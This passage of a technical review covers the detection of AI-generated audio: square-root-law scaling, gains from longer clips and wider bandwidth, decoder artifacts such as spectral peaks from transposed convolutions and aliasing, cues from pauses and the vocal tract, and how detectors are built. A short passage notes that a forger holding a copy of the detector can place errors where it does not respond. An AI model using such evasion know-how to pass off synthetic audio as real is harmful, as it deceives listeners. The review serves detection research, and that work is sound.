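For generators, the law concerns total error. A generator that makes errors at a steady rate is like someone who hides a fixed number of bits per pixel, and Ker notes that the chance of missing the hidden data falls exponentially as the image grows. To stay equally hard to detect, a generator would have to make smaller errors in longer clips. In the worked example, a five-minute song has ten times as many samples as a thirty-second excerpt, so the error in each sample would have to be about a third as large.

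*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and Fridrich, 2008) tested the law on digital images, using three real hiding methods and four detectors, and the results agreed closely with it. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich) then proved a version for files in which each element depends on the one before. This matters for audio because neighbouring samples are correlated, and the proof shows that such correlation doesn't by itself break the square-root relationship.

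The exception is when the hider matches the distribution of genuine files exactly, because then no detector works at any length. The developer of a generator would aim for this match, but Ker points out that nobody could easily confirm that a real system had achieved it.

Hiders can also exceed the square-root law by choosing where to hide the message. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) describes earlier experiments with collections of up to 16,000 images, where the amount that could be hidden safely in n images grew as about n^0.85. Quadrupling the collection let the hider send about 3.2 times as much, compared with twice as much under the square-root law. The proposed explanation was that detectors hardly respond to changes in some images, so a hider with access to a detector can put most of the message in those.

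Dworetzky and Fridrich then gave the two sides different detectors, and the safe amount generally grew more slowly, whichever side had the better detector. The same probably applies to audio. A forger with a copy of the detector could push errors to where it doesn't respond, and longer clips would then improve detection much less. A forger who had to guess which detector was in use would lose part of that advantage.

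### Where real audio departs from the example

Real samples are correlated, which can help or hurt the detector. Suppose the genuine noise is smooth, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring samples, and the clip is thirty seconds long at 16,000 samples per second. If the fault is a constant shift, the 480,000 samples provide as much evidence as about 25,000 independent ones, and the AUROC drops from 0.69 to 0.54. If the fault flips direction at every sample, they provide as much evidence as about 9 million, and the AUROC rises to 0.98.

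Smooth noise drifts, so it can easily look like a constant shift. It almost never alternates at every sample, so a fault that does is easy to detect. More generally, an error is easiest to detect at frequencies where genuine audio has little energy. The obvious objection to the phone-line argument, that correlated samples count as fewer tests, is correct only for errors that resemble the sound around them. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent samples, and in their model dependence always increases the number of samples needed. But that model has each sample lean towards the average of the earlier ones, so it covers only the drifting case.

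A second difference is that genuine audio has no single distribution. Recordings vary by microphone, room and file format, and some will resemble the generator's pattern by chance. Suppose this resemblance varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 0.001 in the units of the example, the same size as the generator's error. The AUROC then falls from 0.875 to 0.73 for thirty seconds of CD-quality stereo, and from above 0.999 to 0.76 for the five-minute song. It cannot rise above 0.76 however long the song is, because extra length averages out variation within a recording but not the effects of the microphone, which are the same throughout.

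Ker warned that statistical models of real media are very inaccurate, so detectors must also work without an exact description of genuine files. In *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010), Ker found a parallel to the square-root law for a detector with imperfect information about genuine files.

Density gives the detector a large advantage at any given level of error, but that advantage shrinks as generators improve. If the error in the example falls tenfold, to 0.0001 standard deviations, the AUROC for the song drops from above 0.999 to 0.64. The detector would need a recording of more than eight hours to restore the original AUROC, and songs and phone calls don't get longer to compensate.

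### What happens when clips get longer

Measurements on speech mostly agree that length helps, at least for very short clips. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting*, wanted to identify a scam call from its opening "Hi". They trained detectors on about 1.8 million clips from six collections and tested them on clips of between half a second and two seconds. The test clips were clean in one condition and went through compression and increasing data loss in five others. These are average equal error rates for three of the detectors, the last being their own design:

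| Detector | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 21.4% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| AASIST | 5.9% | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| S-MGAA with MFCC input | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Every detector they tested improved with length, but most improved more slowly than the worked example predicts. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an equal error rate of 5.9% means the curves for genuine and synthetic clips are 3.1 standard deviations apart. Quadrupling the length should double that distance and cut the error rate to about 0.09%. AASIST reached 1.0%, about ten times as many errors. Only RawNet2 improved more than predicted, and it started from a high error rate. One likely reason most fell short is that some of the variation is between recordings, as in the microphone example, and more of the same recording can't remove it.

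Other studies found similar but less regular gains. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) found that error rates generally fell with longer and cleaner speech, apart from some outliers in groups with few clips. *RawTFNet* (2025) reports that its detector's error rate was above 10% on clips shorter than two seconds, about 5% between two and four seconds, and slightly higher between four and eight seconds. The detector had trained on clips of about four seconds, so it may not have been able to use the extra audio. The error rate fell again beyond eight seconds, though there were fewer clips of that length.

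Half a second of speech can provide some evidence. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.841 at that length for a system that finds synthetic passages spliced into real speech. However, results at similar lengths vary widely between tests. *Fake-Mamba* (2025) reports an equal error rate of 9.44% for the best version of another detector on clips under three seconds, many times higher than the rates Shi and colleagues measured at two seconds. The choice of detector and test material can evidently matter more than a second or two of extra speech.

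Comparisons between short and long clips can also mislead when the clips come from different sources. *MOZAIC* (2026), a benchmark of fake videos with sound, compared three-second and six-second clips. On one task, every AI model scored 5 to 8 percentage points higher on the six-second clips. But the six-second set contained nothing from one generator whose clips the models almost never labelled correctly. With that generator's clips removed from the three-second set, the average gain was 0.1 points. Comparing a detector's results by length on ordinary recordings could produce the same error, since long and short clips often come from different generators.

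Hardly any of this evidence concerns recordings several minutes long, where the bitrate argument should be strongest. Even detectors of AI-generated music often work from short excerpts. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compiled over 361,000 tracks to test eleven music detectors, and by default gave each detector ten seconds chosen at random from a track. At CD quality that is 882,000 samples, about 3% of a five-minute song.

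### What happens when the bandwidth is wider

Raising the sampling rate gives a recording more samples per second, which lets it carry higher frequencies. One way to test whether generators make detectable errors at those frequencies is to remove part of the spectrum and measure how much worse a detector performs.

*What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) did this with speech containing frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. Muting everything between 7,200 and 8,000 hertz, a tenth of the range, raised the equal error rate from 9.5% to 26.2% for a detector built on the speech model XLS-R, and from 8.3% to 27.2% for one built on the speech-recognition model Whisper. No other band mattered as much to either detector, although the Whisper detector did nearly as badly without 800 to 2,400 hertz. Speech usually has little energy near 8,000 hertz, so this fits the calculation about correlated samples,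 where errors in quiet frequencies stand out.

In a second set of tests, by contrast, the lowest band, below 800 hertz, mattered most to the XLS-R detector, whose error rate rose from 21.2% to 32.5% without it. Two detectors built on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes sound as input, did slightly better with the top band muted. Muting a band also leaves a gap in the spectrum that may not have appeared in the detectors' training data. Some of the added errors may come from that gap, in which case they would overstate how much evidence the band contained.

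Another approach is to keep only the high frequencies. In *SONAR* (2025), detectors given nothing below 4,000 hertz had equal error rates between 26% and 33%. Guessing would give 50%, and the same kind of detector usually does far better on full recordings, so in this test the upper half of the spectrum held some, but limited, evidence.

The clearest support for wider bandwidth comes from singing. Most detectors of synthetic singing come from speech research and use 16,000 samples per second, which discards everything above 8,000 hertz. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on four-second clips at 44,100 samples per second, taken from online recordings of 97 singers. In *Joint Fullband-Subband Modeling for High-Resolution SingFake Detection*, they report that their system, which combines a model of the full spectrum with models of separate frequency bands, significantly outperforms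 detectors using 16,000 samples per second. Averaging the band models never beat a single model of the full spectrum, which suggests that some of the evidence lies in how the bands relate to each other.

Wider bandwidth doesn't always help. *Classical Machine Learning Baselines for Deepfake Audio Detection on the Fake-or-Real Dataset* (2026) tested simple detectors on two-second clips at 44,100 samples per second, and on speech that had been played aloud and re-recorded at 16,000. The best detector's equal error rate was 7.3% at the higher sampling rate and 6.6% on the re-recorded speech. Another's fell from 21.7% to 19.5% on the re-recorded speech, and the remaining five changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Re-recording may have added its own differences between the real and fake clips, so the test doesn't isolate bandwidth, but it does show that a detector can do no better with nearly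 three times as many samples per second.

### Is text really the harder case?

The worked example gives a text token and an audio sample the same error of 0.001 standard deviations, and its result depends mostly on this assumption. A token is a whole word or a large part of one, chosen from tens of thousands of options, and a language model can easily be off by more than that. An error of about 0.07 standard deviations per token would make 100 tokens as detectable as thirty seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second.

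Text detectors in 2023 did far better than the worked example predicts. Sadasivan and colleagues tested them on news-style passages of about 300 tokens, written by language models of the time. One detector, which needed no training and judged each passage by the probabilities a language model assigned to its words, had an AUROC of 0.965, compared with the 0.505 that the example would predict. By the same formula, an AUROC of 0.965 on 300 tokens corresponds to an error of about 0.15 standard deviations per token.

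The same calculation can be done for audio. AASIST's equal error rate of 1.0% on two-second clips sampled at 16,000 samples per second corresponds to a separation between real and generated speech of about 0.026 standard deviations per sample. By this estimate, one token carries as much evidence as about 32 audio samples. Thirty seconds of speech has about 4,800 samples per transcript token, so the recording holds roughly 150 times as much evidence as its transcript.

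That estimate is rough, and it combines largely unrelated detectors, test sets and generators. It also assumes that evidence adds up steadily, which the speech results by length suggest overstates the evidence in audio. Still, only a large correction would cancel a factor of 150, so for generators of that period these figures support the premise that speech was easier to detect than its transcript.

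Text detection also improves with length. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as passages got longer, for text from models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. They also estimated the best possible AUROC from how often word sequences occurred in human and AI text, and got 0.58 for single words and 0.97 for sequences of six. This last result is weaker evidence because they used only 500 passages of each kind. In a collection that small, nearly every six-word sequence occurs only once, so two sets of human passages would also have looked very different.

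Language models have improved a lot since then, so figures from 2023 probably overstate how well text detectors work today. Tewari (2025), in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good…*, lists the amount of text as one factor in what a detector can determine, and judges that detectors are unlikely to gain a lasting advantage over generators. He gives no error rates, so this doesn't show how much text a detector would now need.

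Text is also easier to rework. When Sadasivan and colleagues had another model paraphrase the AI-written passages, the AUROC of the detector that needed no training fell from 0.965 to 0.252. Guessing would give 0.5, so the detector was usually scoring the AI passages as more human than the human ones. The paraphrases removed much of the evidence by changing the words while keeping most of the meaning.

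## What traces do generators leave in the waveform?

A decoder produces far more data than it receives. Afchar and colleagues tested Encodec at several settings, including 6,000 bits per second. At that rate, a decoder that outputs 384,000 bits per second produces 64 bits for every bit it receives. They tested DAC at similarly low rates, between 2,000 and 14,000 bits per second.

The decoder's weights don't change once training ends, so the same tokens normally give the same waveform. One second of input is 6,000 bits, so the decoder can produce at most 2^6,000 different seconds of sound. Genuine speech varies far more. The compression results put its entropy at up to 121,000 bits per second, even at 16,000 samples per second, or roughly 2^121,000 equally likely one-second recordings. A test that could check whether a clip was exactly one of the decoder's possible outputs would catch every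 synthetic clip and almost never flag a genuine one, so in principle the total variation distance between the two sources is practically 1.

Nobody could use that test as it stands, because 2^6,000 waveforms are too many to search and saving a clip as an MP3 changes its samples, so it is no longer an exact output. Some decoders, such as the WaveNet system that Kleijn and colleagues tested, also draw random numbers as they run, which makes the set of possible outputs much larger. A practical detector needs a trace that all of a decoder's outputs share and that software can find with little computation. The bottleneck makes such traces likely, because the decoder fills in most of the signal by applying the same rules to every clip. The best understood trace comes from how decoders stretch a short input into a long waveform.

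### How inserted zeros become spectral peaks

Encodec's decoder turns 75 frames per second into 24,000 samples per second, or 320 samples per frame. It does this in stages, each using a layer called a *transposed convolution*, or deconvolution. The layer first inserts zeros between its input values. With a *stride* of 3, for example, it inserts two zeros after each value. It then slides a short list of learned weights, the *kernel*, along the result.

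Suppose the input is a constant, 1, 1, 1, and the kernel is 0.2, 0.5, 0.3. Inserting two zeros after each sample gives 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and so on. The convolution places a copy of the kernel at each 1, so the output is 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3. The constant has become a pattern that repeats every three samples, which is a tone. *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (Pons, Pascual and colleagues, 2020) uses an example like this to explain the faint ringing that such decoders can produce.

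Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, worked out where the tones must fall. Write x[n] for the layer's input and r for its sampling rate. Its spectrum at frequency f is

X(f) = Σ x[n] e^(−2πi f n / r)

Raising the frequency f by the sampling rate r multiplies each term of the signal's Fourier sum by e^(−2πi n), which equals 1 for every whole number n. The spectrum therefore repeats every r hertz. Normally this has no effect, because a signal sampled at rate r holds only frequencies up to r/2, and the repeats lie outside that range.

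Inserting k − 1 zeros after each value moves x[n] to position kn and raises the sampling rate to kr. The zeros add nothing to the sum, so the new spectrum is

V(f) = Σ x[n] e^(−2πi f kn / (kr)) = X(f)

The two k's cancel, and the spectrum is the same function as before. But the valid range now extends to kr/2, so it includes repeats of the spectrum that were previously outside it.

The most visible repeated feature is a peak at 0 Hz, which represents the signal's average value. Values inside a neural network often have an average well away from zero, because many layers add a constant to their output and some replace negative values with zero. Zero insertion copies the peak to r, 2r, 3r and so on, up to kr/2. A stride of 8 gives five peaks, including the original.

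The kernel then multiplies this spectrum by its own. A kernel with only a few weights has a smooth spectrum, so it can raise or lower a whole region but can hardly remove a narrow peak without affecting nearby frequencies. One exception is a kernel of equal weights whose length matches the stride, such as 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 in the example, which cancels every copy. Training could in principle find such a kernel, but it is one specific choice among many.

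Each later layer copies everything it receives, including the copies. Encodec's strides are 8, 5, 4 and 2, so the peaks multiply as follows in the version that works at 24,000 samples per second:

| After the layer with stride | Sampling rate | Highest frequency | Peaks, 75 Hz apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 600 | 300 Hz | 5 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 1,500 Hz | 21 |
| 4 | 12,000 | 6,000 Hz | 81 |
| 2 | 24,000 | 12,000 Hz | 161 |

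The four strides multiply to 320, so the peaks are 24,000/320 = 75 Hz apart, and there are 320/2 + 1 = 161 of them. Later layers can also add constants. A constant that enters the second layer is copied to multiples of 600 Hz, and one that enters the third to multiples of 3,000 Hz, so some peaks should be higher than others. The pattern can therefore act as a fingerprint of the decoder's strides.

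The researchers checked the prediction by plotting the average spectrum after each layer of Encodec's decoder. They used the 48 kHz version, where the same strides put the peaks 150 Hz apart. Peaks appeared at the predicted frequencies, and later layers preserved those from earlier ones. Liu and colleagues tested the same version by passing through it a single spike, which has equal energy at all frequencies. The output's spectrum had regular ripples.

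In a song, the music usually hides the peaks at any given moment. But the melody changes while the peaks stay at the same frequencies, so averaging the spectrum over several minutes smooths the music into a slope and leaves the peaks visible. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* then subtracts the local minimum around each frequency and keeps the range from 5,000 to 16,000 Hz, where there is less melody and MP3 compression usually preserves the signal. A detector built on these peaks exceeded 99% accuracy in several tests. Liu and colleagues instead took the spectrum of the spectrum, which turns evenly spaced peaks into a few sharp spikes. A singer's harmonics are also evenly spaced, but their spacing changes with every note. In their example, a ten-second AI-generated clip had clean spikes and a human recording did not.

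This trace fits the bitrate argument closely. The decoder's strides give a detector the pattern in advance, like the correlator in the worked example, and longer recordings let it average away more of the music. Bandwidth matters just as much. A phone line, which stops at 4,000 Hz, keeps only 54 of the 161 peaks, all at frequencies where speech is loud.

### Why retraining leaves the peaks in place

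If the strides cause the peaks, retraining a decoder on different music should not move the peaks. The researchers tested this by training DAC four times with the same design. They trained two of the models on the Free Music Archive, starting from different random weights. They trained the third on MagnaTagATune and the fourth on MTG-Jamendo.

The peaks were in the same places in all four models and differed only slightly in height. Changing the random initialization or the training data had not moved them, and the strides were among the few things all four models shared. The experiment did not include a DAC with altered strides, which would have tested whether changing the strides moves the peaks. Comparing different decoders partly fills that gap. A simple detector trained on one generator at a time learned clearly different peak positions for DAC, Encodec and Suno. The pattern was blurrier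 for some other generators, and Suno's design is secret, so outsiders cannot check its peaks against its strides.

Speech decoders also differ recognisably from one another. In *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Vocoder Fingerprints of Fake Audio*, Yan, Yi and colleagues (2022) generated speech with eight vocoders and plotted the clips so that those with similar features fell close together. Each vocoder's clips formed a distinct group. This is consistent with a decoder's design leaving a mark, but the plot doesn't show which feature separates the groups, and the vocoders may differ in more than their design.

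Training reduces this regular fault but doesn't fully remove it, even though a second network is trying throughout to tell the decoder's output from real recordings. Pons and colleagues found strong tones in untrained decoders, then compared trained versions on a related task, separating songs into vocals, drums, bass and the rest. Models with transposed convolutions scored 5.35 decibels on a standard measure of separation quality, against 5.17 and 4.62 for two kinds of interpolation, so training had evidently compensated for most of the initial fault. In informal listening, however, tones could still emerge, especially in silent passages and on kinds of sound that the model hadn't trained on.

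Two details of the training process may help the tones survive. The tones resemble the steady pitches in real audio, which makes them harder for the second network to use than the equivalent checkerboard patterns in images. They also have a fixed phase, so a network that does detect them can identify generated audio without learning anything else. Pons and colleagues describe how the developers of an early audio generator prevented this by randomly shifting the phase inside the second network, which presumably also weakened the pressure on the generator to remove the tones.

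### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers a simple chain of transposed convolutions. Real decoders also contain non-linear layers, connections that let a signal skip a layer, and sometimes a normalisation step that could reduce the constant offset. The researchers didn't work out the effect of any of these mathematically. Instead, they found the peaks in the output of complete generators. This is good evidence for the generators they examined, but it doesn't guarantee that others produce the same peaks.

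Non-linear layers turn out to add a trace of their own. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis*, explain it with ReLU, the operation that replaces negative values with zero. Applied to a pure tone of angular frequency ω, it gives

ReLU(sin ωt) = 1/π + (sin ωt)/2 − Σ 2 cos(2kωt) / (π(2k − 1)(2k + 1))

where k runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first term is a constant, so this layer creates exactly the kind of 0 Hz peak that the next transposed convolution will copy. The last term is an endless series of higher tones at even multiples of the original frequency.

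A digital signal can't hold most of those tones. At 24,000 samples per second, the limit is 12,000 Hz. The second harmonic of a 5,000 Hz tone, at 10,000 Hz, fits below that limit, but the fourth, at 20,000 Hz, reappears at 24,000 − 20,000 = 4,000 Hz, an effect called *aliasing*. By the formula, its strength there is about 8% of the tone that passes through. No musical instrument playing that note would produce a tone at 4,000 Hz, because 4,000 isn't a multiple of 5,000. Unlike the peaks from transposed convolutions, aliased tones change frequency as the notes change, so averaging over a song won't isolate them.

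Gu and colleagues say that current decoders produce natural speech but still struggle to produce high-quality music and singing, and they attribute much of the difference to aliasing. Their decoder, which suppresses both kinds of artefact, beat existing systems on singing and music and matched them on speech. Detecting aliasing requires a high bitrate, because the detector must measure weak tones precisely. A low sampling rate also makes detection harder, because it removes the upper frequencies where many of these tones fall.

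The proof is also weaker for decoders that lengthen the signal by interpolation. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* claims that its result still holds for linear interpolation, which is equivalent to inserting zeros and then applying a triangular filter. But linear interpolation leaves a constant input constant, so the copies of its 0 Hz peak disappear. This happens because the triangular filter's spectrum is zero at r, 2r, 3r and so on, where the copies are. Pons and colleagues found that interpolation weakens these tones, which appears to be right.

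*Upsampling layers for music source separation* (2021) describes two kinds of fault in upsampling layers. Some layers add periodic noise that listeners hear as a high-frequency buzz, and others weaken parts of the spectrum, particularly the top. A developer who replaces transposed convolutions with plain interpolation therefore tends to remove the periodic noise but weaken the high frequencies. Weak high frequencies are probably the less useful trace, because old microphones and heavy MP3 compression also remove the top of the spectrum.

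### Phase and high frequencies

Afchar and colleagues tested how much evidence lies in the phase, which an ordinary spectrogram leaves out. They passed 25,000 genuine tracks through several decoders and trained small networks to tell the copies from the originals. The copies had the same music and file format as the originals, so the networks could only tell them apart by the decoders' traces. A network given only the phase was 99.6% accurate, compared with 99.8% for one given only the amplitudes.

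The worst phase errors, which people could hear, came from a pipeline that used a mel spectrogram and Griffin-Lim, an older algorithm that estimates the missing phase. Encodec and DAC were much harder to identify by ear, especially at their highest bitrates. The phase result may also overlap with the spectral peaks, which are regular in phase as well as frequency.

The network that received the raw waveform reached only 95.2%, although the waveform contains everything in the other two versions. Evidently a detector can have every sample and still miss the trace in them. Still, phase is a trace that depends on the signal's density, since a compact description such as a mel spectrogram contains no phase.

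Generators leave a third kind of trace in the high frequencies. Liu and colleagues removed one frequency band at a time from AI-generated songs and counted how many then passed as human. With one of the most accurate detectors, the most songs with vocals passed when 5,600 to 7,200 Hz was removed, and the most instrumentals passed when 12,000 to 18,000 Hz was removed. A second detector, trained on the same data, also depended on other bands, including 8,000 to 12,000 Hz for vocals and frequencies below 800 Hz for instrumentals. Different detectors evidently learn to use different traces, or different parts of the same one.

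Both of the first detector's frequency bands have plausible explanations. Between 5,000 and 8,000 Hz, most of the energy in singing comes from harmonics and the hiss of "s", "sh" and "z". Decoders often exaggerate that hiss, so "sea" sounds more like "shea". Above 12,000 Hz, real instruments produce little energy apart from cymbals, sharp attacks and faint harmonics, but generators sometimes add steady energy there for instruments that should have almost none. Audio at 16,000 samples per second retains only the lower band, so checking the upper band requires a higher sampling rate.

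### The gaps between words

Some of the evidence that speech is synthetic lies in the parts of a recording where nobody is speaking. *Explainable-by-Design Audio Deepfake Detection via Wiener-Hopf Linear Prediction* (Tamiazzo, Milani and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector based on linear prediction. For every window of 1,024 samples, it calculates the 30 weights that best predict each sample from the 30 before it. A small neural network then classifies the clip from the way those weights change over time.

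They tested it on three collections of real and synthetic speech, then retrained it with either the loud or the quiet frames missing. These are the equal error rates:

| Frames used | ASVspoof 2019 | DiffSSD | Fake-or-Real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.97% | 2.95% | 0.56% | 3.16% |
| Quiet frames only | 6.35% | 6.83% | 4.96% | 6.05% |
| Loud frames only | 29.91% | 5.46% | 17.38% | 17.58% |

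Removing the speech harmed detection much less than removing the pauses. Tamiazzo and colleagues suggest that a real room leaves a fading echo after each word, while generators tend to produce clean speech without one. They didn't test this directly. Their "quiet" frames, those below 5% of the clip's maximum energy, probably include soft consonants and breaths as well as silence.

The size of the effect also varies widely. On DiffSSD, which contains speech from diffusion-based generators, losing the quiet frames raised the error rate by only 2.5 percentage points. The much larger effects on the other two collections could come from weaker generators, or partly from differences in how people recorded, trimmed and processed the genuine clips. If the trace depends on a real room's echo, preserving very quiet sounds matters more than a high sampling rate, because an echo in a pause is far quieter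 than the voice. A noisy phone line would probably mask it.

### Pitch, timing and breath

The model that produces the compact description can also leave traces, and these depend much less on the bitrate. Models trained to minimise their average error tend to produce an average voice, which Sun and colleagues describe as generally human but lacking the features of any particular person. This *over-smoothing* gave older systems' speech a flat tone and little expression. It should be milder in systems that pick one reading at random.

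Sun and colleagues list several subtler faults. A generated voice may have a consistent accent on common words but an irregular one on rare words. Many people use a creaky or breathy voice in certain situations, or lengthen the last syllable of a phrase, and few generators model these habits explicitly. Other researchers have improved detectors by using pauses, audible breaths and the small bursts of air at the start and end of words as cues. The sound of a breath is mostly noise, and the decoder has to reproduce its texture. A few bits are enough to record whether the breath comes at a sensible point in the sentence.

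*Pitch Imperfect* (Warren, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such features work on their own. The detector used six measurements per clip, including average pitch, *jitter* and *shimmer*. Jitter is the variation in length from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next, and shimmer is the variation in loudness. On a standard collection of real and synthetic speech, the detector was 93% accurate but had an equal error rate of 24.7%. The equal error rate is more informative because it doesn't depend on the proportion of real and synthetic clips.

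This evidence is real but weak. Warren and colleagues still expect it to last, because they think developers will fix low-level flaws before they master the way people speak. Their reasoning is nearly the reverse of the bitrate argument.

Jitter and shimmer fall between the two. A male voice typically vibrates about 125 times a second and a female voice about 210 times, so a detector gets at most a few hundred cycles to measure per second, compared with thousands of samples. But measuring each cycle takes a reasonably good recording. At 16,000 samples per second, one cycle of a 125 Hz voice lasts 128 samples, so a 1% change in its length is little more than one sample, and on a phone line it is about two-thirds of a sample.

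### Impossible throats

A human voice has to come out of a human throat, and a generator has no such constraint. Blue, Warren and colleagues (2022), in *Who Are You (I Really Wanna Know)?*, used this to detect cloned voices. They modelled the airway from the vocal cords to the lips as a row of 15 short tubes of different widths, each about a centimetre long. Where one tube meets the next, part of the sound reflects back. If their cross-sectional areas are A₁ and A₂, the reflection is

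r = (A₂ − A₁) / (A₂ + A₁)

For instance, a narrowing from 3 to 1 square centimetres gives r = −0.5. Together, the reflections determine which frequencies the airway strengthens. The software starts with a tube of constant width, adjusts the reflections until the model reproduces the spectrum of a short stretch of speech, and converts the reflections into widths. It does this for pairs of neighbouring sounds, such as the "d" and "oh" in "doh".

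For that pair, the airway estimated from the cloned voices was about as wide as a drinking straw. The clones' estimated airways also varied much less than those of real speakers, which fits the idea that generators drift towards an average. The widths summarise the spectrum below 5,000 Hz, so a straw-sized estimate means that the clone's spectrum has a shape that a human airway would be very unlikely to produce.

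Blue and colleagues worked with recordings of 300 people and clones of their voices made with a common open-source tool. They used 51 of the speakers to identify the pairs of sounds that best separated real voices from clones. On the other 249, the detector caught 99.5% of the clones and flagged 2.5% of the genuine speakers. They report that 99.9% of its alarms were correct, but with equal numbers of real and cloned speakers, the detection and false-alarm rates imply a figure closer to 97.5%.

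The detector then failed on nine clips of Barack Obama and Donald Trump from a commercial generator, Lyrebird. When Blue and colleagues chose new pairs of sounds to suit Lyrebird, it caught all nine. They conclude that both generators get the vocal tract wrong, but in different ways. This is plausible, but they tested the new pairs on the same few clips they had used to choose them, which makes success much easier. Both generators are also several years old.

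A high bitrate is hardly necessary because the method ignores everything above 5,000 Hz and reduces each stretch of speech to 15 numbers. Its detection rate from a single sentence was 92.4%.

### Wrong notes and wrong words

Some evidence that a song is AI-generated would survive in a written score. Liu and colleagues used software to extract the chords from 30 AI-generated rock tracks by Suno and Udio, and found that most departed from the conventions of the genre. In one, a sequence in C sharp minor that seemed about to return to its home chord moved from D major to E flat major, which introduced three notes from outside the key. They give no matching count for human rock tracks, and some human songwriters break the rules on purpose. Chord-recognition software also makes mistakes.

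They also found parts that nobody could play, including piano chords with more than ten notes at once, guitar notes beyond the fretboard and wind melodies with no time to breathe. They didn't report how common these parts are. Human recordings can break the same limits, since a producer can layer two piano takes or program a part on a computer.

Generated singing can also contain errors. If the user supplies no lyrics, the generator may produce syllables that fit the rhythm but mean nothing, such as "da-lon sa-vah". With lyrics, it may stress the wrong syllable, such as the first in "together", or blur the consonants.

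Most of these faults would be as apparent in a MIDI file or a lyric sheet as on a CD, because none of them depends on a dense signal. For example, if a song changes chord every two seconds and each chord is one of the 24 major and minor triads, the chord sequence carries at most 2.3 bits per second. A detector that relied on these faults would have about as much evidence to work with as a text detector does.

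## How well do detectors of synthetic speech work?

A useful detector must find traces of synthesis in the waveform, even in speech from generators its developers have never come across. Current results range from almost perfect to no better than guessing. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's detector on ten public speech datasets in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*. Its equal error rate was 0.14% on ASVspoof 5, a standard test, and 11.05% on clips from social media, where the best academic detector they list had 27.65%. Much of this variation depends on how closely a detector's training data resembles the speech it analyzes.

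### How a detector turns sound into a score

King describes every current detector as a feature extractor followed by a classifier. The extractor reduces the recording to a set of numbers, and the classifier turns those numbers into a score. Detectors differ mainly in where the extractor comes from. Engineers can design it by hand, train it on labelled clips, or take it from a large model already trained on unlabelled speech.

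Hand-made features came first. Software groups the frequencies of a spectrogram into M bands and, for each frame, calculates

c_k = Σ log(E_m) cos(πk(m − ½)/M)

where E_m is the frame's energy in band m and the sum runs over the bands. For small k, these numbers capture the broad shape of the spectrum, which depends largely on the shape of the mouth and throat. Larger values of k capture finer ripples. With the bands of a mel spectrogram, the results are MFCCs, which speech recognition relied on for decades. Detectors also use LFCCs, whose evenly spaced bands keep more high-frequency detail, and CQCCs, whose bands get wider in proportion to their frequency. Researchers devised CQCCs shortly after the first ASVspoof competition in 2015, and King considers them still useful.

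The traditional classifier fits one statistical model to frames of genuine speech and another to frames of synthetic speech. Each model is a weighted sum of bell curves. The clip's score is then

score = Σ [log p(x_t | synthetic) − log p(x_t | genuine)]

where x_t is the list of features for frame t and the sum runs over all frames. Each frame adds a little evidence, much as each sample does in the bitrate argument. Sun and colleagues say that these detectors did well on the kinds of synthetic speech in their training data but coped poorly with compression and with new generators.

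Later detectors learn their own features. RawNet2 takes four seconds of waveform at 16,000 samples per second. A fixed bank of 20 filters splits the sound into frequency bands, and six blocks of learned filters detect patterns in them. A recurrent layer processes the output in time order to summarise the clip, and the final layers produce the score. AASIST starts with a similar encoder but represents moments in time and frequency bands as connected points in a network. It learns which points to compare, so it can detect a fault that involves one band at one moment. Other detectors start from a spectrogram and process it much as an image classifier would.

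All of these networks learn from labelled clips. If p is the network's probability that a clip is synthetic, and y is 1 for synthetic clips and 0 for genuine ones, training adjusts the network to reduce

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

over N clips. A synthetic clip that gets p = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one that gets p = 0.01 adds 4.6, so training concentrates on confident mistakes. The formula rewards any difference between the two sets of clips, whether or not it has anything to do with how a generator works.

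Most of the strongest detectors now start from a *self-supervised* model, which learns from speech without labels. In training, wav2vec 2.0 hides parts of a recording and learns to pick the right content for each gap from several candidates. XLS-R is trained the same way on many languages, and WavLM is also trained on noisy and overlapping speech. In a second stage, called *fine-tuning*, developers add a small classifier and train it, usually together with the original model, on labelled genuine and synthetic clips.

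*Teffic-Audio* (2026), a technical report by the Amphion Team, describes a recent detector. Its 24-layer speech model produces 1,024 numbers for each frame. A pooling layer uses four sets of weights to calculate the weighted average and spread of these numbers over the clip, and a small network turns the result into a probability.

Self-supervised models are attractive because they have learned from genuine speech, which doesn't change when a new generator comes out. King warns, however, that fine-tuning can fit such a large model too closely to its synthetic examples, which improves results on familiar generators but may harm them on unfamiliar ones. Some developers therefore adjust only a small number of parameters. Many competition entries also combine the scores of several detectors.

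### ASVspoof from 2015 to 2024

The ASVspoof competitions have provided many of the field's standard tests. They began with the narrower problem of protecting systems that verify a speaker's identity by voice. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) describes the design of the 2015 edition. The organisers used ten methods of making fake speech, seven based on voice conversion and three on speech synthesis. The final test included all ten, but the training data included only five. The final test had 184,000 synthetic clips and 9,404 genuine ones, all from 46 speakers.

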